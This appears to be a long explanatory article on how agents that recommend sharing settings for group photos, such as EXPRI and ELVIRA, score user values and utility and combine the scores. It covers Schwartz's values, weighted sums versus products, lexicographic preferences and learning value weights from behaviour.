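# Value-aligned, utility-driven and explainable agents: how the three requirements combine and conflict

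## What do value-aligned, utility-driven and explainable mean?

A software agent is a program that takes in a situation and chooses or recommends an action. When it works on behalf of one person, that person may want its choices to agree with their morality, bring them some benefit, and come with reasons they can understand. Researchers call such an agent value-aligned, utility-driven and explainable. Each term has a longer history in other fields, such as utility in economics and value alignment in the ethics of AI, but their combination as a single specification comes from research on group photos on social networks. The most fully documented examples are EXPRI (2020) and ELVIRA (2021–2022), two agents that recommend who may see a photo of several people.

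### The photo and the requirements

Alice wants to post a photo that also shows Bob and Charlie. She would be happy for friends of friends to see it. Bob wants only people he knows directly and fairly well to see it. Charlie does not mind if it spreads further, but only through very close relationships. On most platforms Alice decides, because she is the uploader. Bob and Charlie, the co-owners, can untag themselves or ask her to take the photo down, but by then other people may have seen it. Researchers call this a multiuser privacy conflict.

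Such conflicts are common and mostly mild. *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 496 uploaders and 537 co-owners about their most recent conflict. About 70% of each group rated its severity 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. Of the uploaders, 68% said that they generally remove a photo once it has caused a conflict, and only 3% that they restrict who can see it. The respondents were American crowdworkers who already shared photos online, so the percentages may not carry over to social media users at large. Still, they suggest that an agent could help by recommending a smaller audience, since few uploaders chose that over removing the photo.

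*Value-Aligned and Explainable Agents for Collective Decision Making* (Mosca, 2020) draws on this survey and related studies to list requirements for any model meant to help with these conflicts. One is that the model should be value-driven, meaning that it helps promote human values, because users weigh compromises knowing that their decisions affect other people. An agent that does this for a particular user is value-aligned, which means it behaves according to that user's moral preference. Mosca uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account of values as socially desirable concepts that work as mental goals and that people rank differently. If Alice ranks benevolence above power, her agent should concede more to Bob and Charlie than it would for a user with the opposite ranking.

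A model should also be utility-driven, which for Mosca means that it considers solutions by their personal advantage or disadvantage to the users involved. *Towards a Value-driven Explainable Agent for Collective Privacy* (Mosca, Such and McBurney, 2020) applies this to photo sharing. A user gains utility when people she wants to reach can see the photo, and loses utility when the agent shuts those people out or lets in people she wanted to keep out. Finally, a model should be explainable, meaning that it can explain its processes so that users understand its solutions and their effects.

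The other two requirements were adaptability and role-agnosticism. Adaptability means that the model behaves differently for users with different preferences, since people manage privacy in different ways and in different contexts. Role-agnosticism means that the model treats the uploader and co-owners alike. In Mosca and colleagues' model, each user's agent scores every candidate setting, and the uploader's agent adds up the scores. This treats users equally because the total is the same whatever order their scores are added in.

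Mosca believed that the requirements on the list were necessary, but did not claim that the list was complete. The user studies that might have tested this belief were still to come. Other designers have started from different lists. *PACCART* (2023), which presents a later privacy agent for the same kind of conflict, includes concealment. While negotiating, the agent should reveal as little as possible about its user's privacy constraints, since those constraints are private information too. Concealment could conflict with explainability, because a full account to Alice of why her audience shrank would have to mention what Bob wanted.

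### Two senses of utility

"Personal advantage or disadvantage" is a narrow sense of utility, counted separately from the user's moral values. In the broad sense, utility is a number that represents everything a decision-maker cares about, including moral concerns. The broad sense fits the view that a preference is an overall judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, denies that expected advantage can define them. He holds that preferences are total, meaning that they take into account whatever the person judges relevant. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) disputes this account and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference. The distinction between the two senses of utility does not depend on this dispute, because it requires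 only that a ranking can include moral considerations or leave them out.

Suppose Alice would enjoy a wide audience but hates the thought of embarrassing Bob. Under the narrow sense of utility, the wide audience scores well on utility but badly on her values, so her agent faces a conflict. Under the broad sense, utility already includes her concern for Bob, which lowers the wide audience's score. The highest-scoring option therefore takes her values into account and doesn't conflict with them.

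So the claim that respecting a user's values lowers utility makes sense only for narrow utility, or for a function that was meant to be broad but leaves out some of the user's values. A designer who fits a function to likes and comments and then labels it "Alice's utility" has made this omission. A designer who adds a separate score for values to a function that is already broad makes the opposite mistake and counts Alice's morality twice.

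Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes morality and self-interest as separate domains, each with its own standard, so one action can be right by the standard of self-interest and morally wrong. Some philosophers add an "all-things-considered" standpoint that covers every domain at once, but its existence is controversial. Broad utility doesn't seem to presuppose this standpoint, because a broad utility function only has to record how Alice does rank her options, and she can rank them whether or not there is a fact about how she ought to, all things considered. The controversy does cast doubt on any further claim that she ought to choose an option because she ranks it highest.

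### Comparing options on two criteria

Each option gets one score for narrow utility and another for values. The figures below are invented for illustration and cover only Alice's side.

| Sharing setting | Utility for Alice | Agreement with her values | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of friends | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Common friends of all three | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Common friends, faces blurred | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
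| Bob's close friends only | 1 | 9 | 5 |

One option dominates another when it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. In symbols, x dominates y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i and xᵢ > yᵢ for some i, where xᵢ is the score of option x on criterion i. The unblurred photo, shown to the same people, dominates the blurred one because it scores the same on values and higher on utility. If Alice cares only about values and utility, she has no reason to pick the blurred photo.

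None of these four options dominates another. Together they make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. Moving from one of them to another always gains on one criterion and loses on the other, so the front rules out some options but doesn't determine which of the four to choose.

To choose, the agent needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns several scores into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies the utility score by a weight w between 0 and 1, multiplies the values score by 1 − w, and adds the results. Friends of friends then scores 1 + 8w, Bob's close friends 9 − 8w, and common friends always 4. For any w, at least one of the first two scores is 5 or more, so no weight selects common friends, even though that compromise is on the Pareto front.

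This limitation is general. Where the Pareto front bends inwards, it can contain options that no linear weighting favours, as Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, studied the problem in agents that learn by trial and error from several rewards at once. One of their test environments, a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the number of steps to reach it, has a front with this inward bend. They trained the agent under 11 different weightings and also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which picks the option whose worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. In the table, the ideal point would be 9 on both criteria. Each extreme falls 8 short on one criterion and common friends falls 5 short on both, so with equal weights this rule picks common friends.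 Across all their experiments, though, Shah and Jeewa found that the performance of both rules depended heavily on the environment and the shape of the front, and that both often lost good solutions the agent had already found. Mosca and colleagues use neither rule. Their agent multiplies a utility score by a value score.

The agent could also get around the problem by tossing a coin between the two extremes. This gives 5 on each criterion on average, which is better than the compromise on both. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) note in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that such mixtures can make a much smaller set of solutions sufficient, but that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Bob might well feel the same about his photo, since he has to live with one outcome rather than the average.

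### One number or several?

The simplest argument for a single function is that an agent ends up doing one thing, so something has to rank its options. Hayes and colleagues, who mostly argue the other side, grant that a known scalarisation ranks all of an agent's possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation) and reduces the task to an ordinary single-objective one. A weighted sum is typically the right form when the criteria are goods with market prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats the scalarisation as part of the user's utility, and hence as part of the problem, so computing the whole Pareto front is often unnecessary.

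The boldest version of this view is in "Reward is Enough" (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which proposes that maximising reward is sufficient for all intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues quote the paper as saying that a single reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. They reply that a list of rewards is the more general case, because a single reward is a list of length one.

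Some people's preferences are lexicographic, meaning that one criterion takes absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. Alice might refuse to give up any of a child's privacy for any amount of enjoyment. Vamplew and colleagues also object that no single number can represent such an ordering. That is true when the criteria vary continuously, but it is less of a worry with a handful of sharing settings, since any complete ranking of a short list can be written as numbers.

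The practical objections from Hayes and colleagues seem harder to answer. An engineer who combines every aim into one reward has to guess the weights, check the resulting behaviour, and guess again. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of an industrial clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results; the second examined several ways of combining the two aims and found some better policies. Guessing the weights also leaves the engineer to decide what matters, when that decision belongs to the user. Users also change their minds, and an agent with one fixed function then needs retraining or updating. Knoks and Slavkovik add that a single reward leaves only one respect in which an action can be good, whereas smoking a cigarette is pleasant now and bad for one's health. They also argue that reasons of different kinds do not always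 add up.

The arguments for a single score mostly concern the moment when the agent chooses an action, while the arguments for several scores mostly concern what happens before and after. A designer can therefore get much of the benefit of both by keeping the scores separate and combining them late, with a rule that the user can see and change. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) outlines such an agent. It tells the user about the privacy trade-offs in a situation, updates its model of the user from their feedback, and then picks an action on the Pareto front between privacy and utility. It consults the user again only when it is very uncertain or the context is new.

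### Three things called explainability

Hayes and colleagues also object that a single reward number makes an agent's choices hard to explain. For example, a household robot might smash a vase, and its owner might ask why it didn't swerve. If the robot learned from one overall reward, it can only report that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. If it kept its objectives separate, it can report that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase almost to zero but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then challenge the decision, perhaps because the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or because the estimate was correct but the owner would have accepted a minor collision with the dog.

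Researchers in this area use "explainable" to mean at least three things. One is that a person can inspect how the agent reached its decision. For Alice's photo, this might require a record of every sharing setting the agent considered, how each one scored, and what counted against it. Few users would want to read such a record, but an auditor might.

Another is an account that the agent gives after the decision, perhaps a sentence or two on Alice's screen. The agent can draw this account from the record or produce it in some other way, so the account may or may not be faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the decision. Knoks and Slavkovik cite a survey of AI research that separates explanation from justification, where a justification shows why a decision is a good one but may not show how the system reached it. "Sharing with common friends protects everyone's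 privacy" could be a sound justification for a setting that the agent had picked at random. The two papers of 2020 differ slightly on this distinction. Mosca asks for an explanation of the model's processes, while Mosca and colleagues ask for a model that can justify its output by explaining its processes, which does not separate justification from explanation.

The most demanding kind of explainable agent can converse about its reasons. Alice asks why the agent did not recommend friends of friends. This is a request for a contrastive explanation, which says why the agent chose one option over another she had in mind. The agent tells her that Bob would have minded, and she asks whether blurring his face would have helped. To answer, the agent needs information about the options it rejected as well as the one it chose, and it has to work out what Alice means.

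Mosca borrows a distinction from the AI researcher Tim Miller that applies across these uses. An explainable agent needs a cognitive process, which determines what information an explanation requires, and a social process, which conveys that information to the user. The 2020 design had only the cognitive process. The agent gathered material for an explanation by tracking its own reasoning about which setting to offer or accept, but the best way to convey it was left to future work. Mosca and colleagues list explainability among the requirements that their architecture satisfies, though they say in the same paper that the cognitive process is necessary but not sufficient for it. In the 2020 design, "explainable" therefore described an agent that tracked its reasons but could not yet present them to Alice in a form tested on users.

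## How can an agent find out what a user's morality recommends?

EXPRI and ELVIRA both score each sharing setting by how well it agrees with the user's ranking of values. The scoring involves a questionnaire that the user answers, a table of which settings promote which values, and a sum. The designer writes the table, and so makes much of the moral judgement.

### From a person to a value order

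Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values conflict. Someone who cares about tradition, for example, tends to care about conformity too. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) recount in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that Schwartz based the theory on both theoretical work and a cross-cultural analysis of how people rate the importance of different values.

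Two axes through the circle give four broader directions. Openness to change, which covers acting dynamically and independently, lies opposite conservation, which covers caution and self-restraint. Self-transcendence, which covers tolerance and altruism, lies opposite self-enhancement, which covers authority and concern for one's image. EXPRI and ELVIRA use only these four directions. This keeps the agents simple but merges values that a user might want to keep apart. For example, self-transcendence includes both benevolence, which concerns the people one is close to, and universalism, which concerns everyone. The agent could therefore fail to distinguish a user who puts her friends far ahead of strangers from one with the opposite priorities.

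ELVIRA finds a user's order of values with the 21-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents say how similar that person is to them. An item might describe someone who likes taking risks or who thinks it important to help the people around them. Respondents don't have to say in the abstract how much "conservation" matters to them, which most people would probably find hard. The European Social Survey has used this version since 2002, and ELVIRA's designers judged Schwartz's instruments more reliable than those of rival theories.

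The answers record how much each value matters to the user, but the agent keeps only the order of the values. A user who slightly prefers conservation to openness can therefore get the same ranking as one who finds openness almost worthless. The circle suggests that some of the 24 possible rankings of the four directions should be rare, such as those that put self-transcendence first and its opposite, self-enhancement, second. The agent accepts all 24 and makes no further use of the oppositions.

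Users are unlikely to fill in 21 items every time they post a photo. ELVIRA's designers argue that they don't need to, because a person's value order stays relatively stable over a lifetime. The agent can ask once at sign-up and check again every few years. Tzeng and Dignum put more weight on change, because major life experiences can shift a person's values and a society that becomes more worried about the environment may start to put sustainability first. These positions seem compatible if most change is slow, since the occasional check would catch it. But even a stable value order may recommend different things in different situations.

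### From values to sharing settings

Nothing in Schwartz's theory says who should see a photo. A designer has to decide which settings promote each value and which demote it. ELVIRA's designers read the four directions like this:

| Direction | General meaning | What promotes it in a photo conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Dynamic, independent action | Accepting a compromise that nobody had asked for |
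| Conservation | Caution and self-restraint | Protecting people's security, for instance with a smaller audience |
| Self-transcendence | Tolerance and altruism | Making the others happy, for instance by choosing a co-owner's setting |
| Self-enhancement | Authority and self-image | Getting one's own way |

These readings are sensible, but a designer could defend others. An independent-minded user might express openness to change by refusing the compromise. Conservation includes tradition, which could favour showing a wedding photo to the whole extended family. Making the others happy also differs from doing right by them. For example, Charlie may be delighted to have a photo shared widely even though it will embarrass him at work next month.

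Tzeng and Dignum think this problem is general. They regard Schwartz's theory as a good starting point, but find its values too abstract to link directly to behaviour in most cases. Their example is a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends it because it is good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the same value, self-transcendence. Their article is a position paper without experiments, but the example is enough to show that a value recommends an action only when combined with a view about what the action does and which effects count.

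ELVIRA's designers acknowledge that it is unclear which values an agent should represent, and how. They point out that their agent would work with another list of values or another table. That is true of the software, but whoever writes the new table would still have to decide which values to represent and how.

### From ranks to a score

Once the agent has an order and a table, the rest is arithmetic. The user's first value gets weight 4, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. The agent multiplies each weight by +1 if the setting promotes the value, by −1 if it demotes it and by 0 if it does neither, and then adds the results. In symbols,

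v = Σ (5 − i) × prom(oᵢ), for i = 1 to 4,

where oᵢ is the value in place i and prom(oᵢ) is +1, 0 or −1. Scores run from −10 to 10.

EXPRI's designers worked out a compromise setting for Alice, Bob and Charlie that lets friends of friends see the photo if every link in the chain is fairly close.

| User | Value order, first to last | Effect of the compromise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Openness, self-enhancement, conservation, self-transcendence | +, −, +, + | 4 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
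| Bob | Conservation, openness, self-transcendence, self-enhancement | −, +, +, + | −4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 2 |
| Charlie | Self-transcendence, conservation, openness, self-enhancement | +, −, +, − | 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 2 |

The compromise suits Alice's values in every respect except that she doesn't get her own way. It demotes conservation, Bob's most important value, because he wanted a smaller audience, but his score is still positive.

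Bob might object to that, because he ranked conservation first without saying by how much. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 imply that his second and third values together outweigh his first, which he never said. Suppose his ranking is lexicographic, meaning that each value takes absolute priority over those below it. Weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 would represent this, because even the largest possible difference on the lower values could not make up for a difference on a higher one. Bob's score would then be −27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = −14. The ranking is the same, but the agent now reports that the compromise goes badly against his morality. The sign matters because the agent then multiplies this score by the user's utility.

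A ranking alone settles some cases. If a setting demotes one value but promotes another that the user ranks higher, the higher value weighs at least as much and cancels the loss. Alice's only minus is in second place, with a plus above it, so her score can't fall below zero under any positive weights that follow her order. Charlie's score can't either, because each of his two minuses has its own plus above it. Bob's minus is in first place, so no higher value can cancel it. A designer could have the agent check for this and ask a follow-up question only when the sign of the score depends on the weights.

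The table can matter as much as the weights. In EXPRI's example, all three friends earn credit for self-transcendence when they settle on the compromise. ELVIRA's example reuses the same friends and compromise, but Alice earns no such credit there. She would earn it by accepting the setting Bob had asked for. If Charlie lost the credit too, his score would drop from 2 to −3 + 2 − 1 = −2, even though his values, the photo and the audience would be unchanged.

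### Do general values predict particular choices?

Another limitation is that the table compares a setting with what Alice and the co-owners asked for, but doesn't include what the photo shows. The content affects the result only indirectly, by influencing which audience each person prefers. Alice can't tell the agent that self-transcendence should count for more when the photo shows a child.

A value order seems to leave out much of what people consider when they decide how to share a photo. In a study of ELVIRA, 335 participants imagined themselves in six photo conflicts and explained why they would accept or refuse the recommended setting. In the 1,945 usable answers, the most common considerations were the content of the photo and the consequences of sharing it, followed by privacy. One participant worried that sharing a wedding photo more widely could cause complications between the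 bride and groom. The analysis was exploratory, however, and only some of the participants were judging recommendations that took values into account.

Tzeng and Dignum add that people trade off their values over time. Someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by skipping a car trip at the weekend. An observer who saw only the drive would underestimate how much this person cares about the environment. EXPRI and ELVIRA score every photo separately, so they cannot represent a user who gives way to Bob this week and expects her turn next week.

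*ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing how well general values predict what someone will choose. Its system uses six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. Instead of writing a table by hand, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 invent scenarios, list possible actions for each, and score every action from −1 to 1 on each value. Automatic filtering and human review left 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions, which the researchers used to train a small neural network to score actions it had not seen before.

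The network's value scores for scenarios were within 0.2 of the dataset's scores 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the best general-purpose language model tested. Since the dataset's scores began as GPT-4's judgements, this mostly shows that the network learned the dataset. It gives little evidence about whether the scores match what any particular user means by fairness.

The study with people is more informative. Forty participants rated how important each value was to them from 0 to 1, then ranked the possible actions in 11 household scenarios. ValuePilot ranked the same actions by comparing them in pairs on each value and weighting the comparisons by the participant's ratings. Its top action matched the participant's first choice 46.1% of the time. GPT-4o mini, the best of the language models tested, matched it 34.8% of the time when given the same ratings. Newer language models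 have since replaced those tested, so the gap may not hold for current ones.

Luo and colleagues also made a comparison that matters more for an agent like ELVIRA. When they removed the participants' ratings but kept the rest of the system, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 31.8%. So what people say about their values in general helps predict what they will choose in a particular case, but it is far from enough, as the full system still got more than half of the first choices wrong.

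The true link may also be weaker than these figures suggest. Participants practised on three scenarios and then revised their ratings, and the researchers asked them to rank the actions according to their value tendencies. People deciding whether to post a photo are not reminded of their values in this way. Happiness and energy are also closer to personal benefit than to morality, so some of the accuracy may come from predicting what participants would enjoy.

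Luo and colleagues also removed the step that adjusts an action's score according to how strongly the scenario involves each value. Agreement over the whole ranking fell from 73.2% to 70.0%. First-choice accuracy fell by 2.5 points, less than the margin of about 4 points they report for the full system. This is weak evidence about how much context matters, because the network still used the scenario as input when it scored the actions.

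ELVIRA's own trials can't show how much the questionnaire contributed. Participants whose recommendations used values got a score based on their own ordering of values, and no group got a score based on somebody else's.

### Learning values from choices

An agent could instead watch what the user does and work out which values would explain it. If it only imitated the user, without representing any values, it couldn't explain its choices in terms of the user's morality. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that keeps the values explicit. It first learns what each value means in a domain, which they call the value's grounding, and then how much weight a particular agent gives to each value. The grounding serves the same purpose as ELVIRA's table, and the learned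 weights replace the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1.

They illustrate this with a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, where numbers closer to zero are better. The highway is slightly slower but uses much less fuel, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so the highway scores better overall. Its advantage in sustainability outweighs its disadvantage in efficiency, even though efficiency matters more to the driver.

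EXPRI's method would give the opposite answer. With two values the rank weights are also 2 and 1, but the method records only that the city route promotes efficiency and demotes sustainability, not by how much. The city route gets 2 − 1 = 1 and the highway gets −2 + 1 = −1. Keeping the amounts also has a drawback, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out, because the meaning of "twice the weight" then depends on the units in which the agent measures time and fuel.

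To learn a grounding, the method needs comparisons that say how much better one option is on a single value. Each comparison is a number y between 0 and 1, calculated as

y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)),

where A and B are the scores of the two options on that value. If they are equally good, y is 0.5. For the city route against the highway, y is about 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. A neural network starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them until they reproduce these numbers. A bare statement that the city route is more efficient would not be enough, because the driver's choice depends on how much efficiency she gives up for how much fuel. People can rarely supply such exact figures. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each option on a scale and converting the ratings with the same formula.

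The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for goals that would explain observed behaviour. The program starts with a trial set of weights, works out how an agent with those weights would act, and compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the comparison.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good practice and proper precautions) against proximity (putting saving lives above almost everything else). In the other, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai. The method learned each value's grounding from 10,000 comparisons in the first simulation and 7,000 in the second. The learned groundings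 ranked random pairs of action sequences in the same order as the true groundings in at least 98.7% of cases in the firefighter simulation and in all cases in the driving simulation.

The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly, estimating 0.201 and 0.800 for a simulated agent whose weights were 0.2 and 0.8. The drivers' weights were harder to recover. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. With these estimates, it still reproduced the driver's routes perfectly and ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly. The estimates were wrong because fast roads also tend to save fuel, so several combinations of weights lead to the same routes.

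This error may be harmless if the agent only has to choose routes. But it matters if the agent tells the driver what she cares about, because it would wrongly say that she cares about the environment. It could also lead to bad advice when the two values favor different routes, for example when a new road is fast but wastes fuel. Photo sharing may well have the same problem. If a smaller audience usually both protects Alice's security and pleases Bob, the agent can't tell from her choices which of the two she wanted.

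These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the researchers designed the simulated agents to satisfy them. Each agent combined its values in a weighted sum, as the method assumes. The researchers also gave the program each agent's complete decision rule to estimate the weights from, whereas a real system would have only a limited sample of behaviour. They say it is unclear how far the results apply to real data. They have tried a related method on real data, but for the values of whole societies and for one-off choices.

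The method also assumes that everyone in the domain understands each value in roughly the same way and that people differ only in how much weight they give it. The two people arguing about the factory break this assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give another example, in which some people understand fairness as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work. They expect the assumption to be realistic in some fields, such as medical ethics, but not in multicultural societies.

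The most troublesome assumption for an agent like Alice's is that values drive choices, and that needs, goals and other motives only break ties. Alice also shares photos because she enjoys the attention. A program that treats her choices as expressions of her values will count that enjoyment as one of them. It will learn something closer to her utility in the broad sense, leaving her agent with no separate measure of what her morality recommends. Weakness of will causes a similar error. If Alice often overshares and regrets it, her behaviour suggests that she cares little about other people's privacy, while a questionnaire would at least record what she thinks she should care about.

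Learning from choices doesn't remove the problem of context either if the agent learns only one set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues plan to study drivers who usually put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. A neural network could learn such patterns, but users would struggle to see what it had learned. The researchers would rather give the agent several sets of simple weights, each with a readable rule for when it applies. The agent would then have to learn where each context begins and ends, and they leave open whether it can do so from behaviour alone.

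## How can utility and moral values be weighed in one choice?

An agent that scores each sharing setting for utility and for value still has to choose one setting. It can use any of several simple rules, but different rules can lead to different choices from the same scores. EXPRI and ELVIRA multiply the two scores, which favours balanced settings but also ranks some settings below others that are worse in every respect.

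### One set of scores, several answers

Suppose Alice's agent is considering three settings. Setting A has a large audience, which she would enjoy, but it goes slightly against her values. Setting C suits her values best but brings her little enjoyment, and B lies in between. The invented scores below list utility first and the value score second.

| Rule | A (20, −2) | B (12, 4) | C (5, 8) | Choice |
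|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility + value | 18 | 16 | 13 | A |
| Utility + 1.5 × value | 17 | 18 | 17 | B |
| Utility + 2 × value | 16 | 20 | 21 | C |
| Utility × value | −40 | 48 | 40 | B |
| Best value score, with utility only to break ties | −2 | 4 | 8 | C |
| Most utility, among settings with a value score of at least 0 | ruled out | 12 | 5 | B |

None of the three settings dominates another, so each choice is defensible. The rules differ in how much utility Alice would give up for a better value score.

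### Adding the scores

A weighted sum trades utility for values at a fixed rate. With a weight of 1.5, the agent gives up to 1.5 points of utility for one more point on values, however much of either Alice already has. Moving from A to B loses 8 points of utility and gains 6 on values, so it is worthwhile at any weight above 8/6, or about 1.33. Moving from B to C loses 7 and gains 4, so it is worthwhile above 1.75. The agent therefore recommends B only for weights between 1.33 and 1.75, and few users could say whether their own weight is 1.7 or 1.8.

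Trading one criterion for another at a fixed rate is also often unrealistic. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014), a tutorial on choosing with several criteria, gives the example of someone willing to work for $50 an hour. At a fixed rate, this person would be as willing to work a 20-hour day as an 8-hour one. Most people would want more pay for the later hours because they would have less free time left.

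The weight also only makes sense for particular units. ELVIRA's value scores run from −10 to 10, but its utility scores have no fixed limit, because they grow with the number of people who can see the photo. Suppose Alice doubles her circle of friends and the utility of every setting doubles. With a weight of 2, the totals for A, B and C become 36, 32 and 26. Her agent now recommends A instead of C, although her values and how much she thinks they matter have not changed.

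Designers usually deal with this by normalising, which means converting scores to a common scale before adding them. There are several ways to normalise, and the choice can decide the result. Tofallis gives an example of two candidates who score (9, 3) and (1, 8) on criteria weighted 2/5 and 3/5. If each score is divided by the highest score on that criterion, the second candidate wins narrowly, by 0.644 to 0.625. If each is divided by the total of the scores on that criterion instead, the first candidate wins by 0.524 to 0.476.

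In another of Tofallis's examples, removing the two weakest of five candidates and normalising again reverses the order of the other three. Similarly, if Charlie proposed an extra, unwanted setting for Alice's photo, it could change the highest score on one criterion and so change which of the other settings the agent recommends.

Even with well-chosen units, a weighted sum can pass over a balanced option, as it did with the common friends setting. If three settings score (20, 0), (0, 20) and (9, 9) and the weights add up to 1, one of the extremes always gets at least 10, while the balanced setting gets only 9. Tofallis recounts that this problem arose in Poland after a law required public bodies to be more open about how they weighted the criteria for tenders. The organisers found that they had to accept either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

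### Multiplying the scores

The product of the two scores is 0 for each of the extreme settings and 81 for (9, 9), so multiplying selects the balanced setting. It would still do so if the extreme settings scored (20, 1) and (1, 20), because their products would each be 20.

Multiplying favours balance because the amount of utility that a point on values is worth depends on Alice's current scores. At B, which scores (12, 4), one more point on values adds 12 to the product, as much as three more points of utility. At C, which scores (5, 8), it adds only 5, as much as 0.625 points of utility. The agent will therefore give up a lot of utility to improve a poor value score and much less to improve a good one. In percentage terms the trade-off is constant, since a small percentage gain on one criterion makes up for about the same percentage loss on the other.

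When utility and value scores are multiplied, their units don't affect Alice's own choice. If her circle of friends doubles, every product doubles and her options stay in the same order. ELVIRA's designers multiply for this reason and say that doing so gives utility and values equal weight regardless of their ranges. The advantage weakens when the agent adds up several people's scores, because someone with many close friends tends to have larger scores and so more influence on the total.

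Multiplication also allows unequal weights, which Tofallis writes as exponents. If Alice cares more about values, her agent can multiply utility by the square of the value score. B then gets 12 × 16 = 192 and C gets 5 × 64 = 320, so C wins. (A designer would have to keep the minus sign when squaring A's value score of −2.) EXPRI and ELVIRA have no such exponent, so two users with the same scores get the same recommendation, even if one would sacrifice much more for her morality than the other.

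The values questionnaire ranks values against one another and not against utility, so it doesn't supply this information. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* reviewed 57 articles and found that many frameworks also rank values by importance. An agent can use such a ranking to put security above achievement, but not to work out how much enjoyment a gain in security is worth.

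Tofallis suggests asking the user how many units of one criterion she would give up to improve the other by one unit, and whether she would accept the same rate across the whole range of available options. If she would, the agent should add the scores. If not, the agent should ask whether she would accept a fixed rate in percentages, and multiply the scores if she would. Some people will accept neither rate, and then neither rule fits. Alice would probably need these questions put in terms of particular friends who could or couldn't see the photo, since a "point of utility" means little to her.

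The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference. Tofallis compared a published ranking of British business schools, which normalised and added four criteria, with one that multiplied the raw figures. Across 83 schools, the average difference was less than one place. This may be partly because schools that do well on one criterion often do well on the others. Photo conflicts are a harder test, because the settings that matter most are those where utility and values conflict.

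The main weakness of multiplication is that it needs scales with a true zero. Zero years of experience means no experience, so it makes sense to say that one candidate has twice as much as another. A value score of 0 in EXPRI or ELVIRA usually means that the promoted and demoted values cancel out, and whether they do depends on the designer's choice of 4, 3, 2 and 1 as weights.

A designer can avoid negative numbers by adding a constant to every value score, but the size of the constant can change which option wins. If the agent adds 10, A scores 20 × 8 = 160 and B scores 12 × 14 = 168, so B wins. If it adds 12, A scores 20 × 10 = 200 and B scores 12 × 16 = 192, so A wins. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because the constant adds the same amount to every total.

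### Putting values first

An agent can also refuse to trade values for utility at all. Under a lexicographic rule that puts values first, it would choose C over B even if B's utility were 12,000.

There is a mathematical case that such preferences are coherent. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, start from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based on four conditions:

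- Completeness means that the person can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity means that someone who ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, also ranks p at least as high as r.
- Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.
- Continuity means that if q lies between p and r in the ranking, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

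Someone who meets all four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that if only continuity is dropped, the person's preferences correspond to a list of utilities compared in order from first to last. Giving one criterion absolute priority is therefore compatible with the other three conditions.

Continuity fails if, for example, Alice thinks revealing where a child lives is infinitely worse than any other outcome. She would rather share a photo widely than narrowly if both were safe. Continuity requires some small risk to the child at which she would be indifferent between sharing widely with that risk and sharing narrowly with none. But Alice prefers sharing widely only when the risk is exactly zero and rejects it at any higher risk, so no level of risk makes her indifferent.

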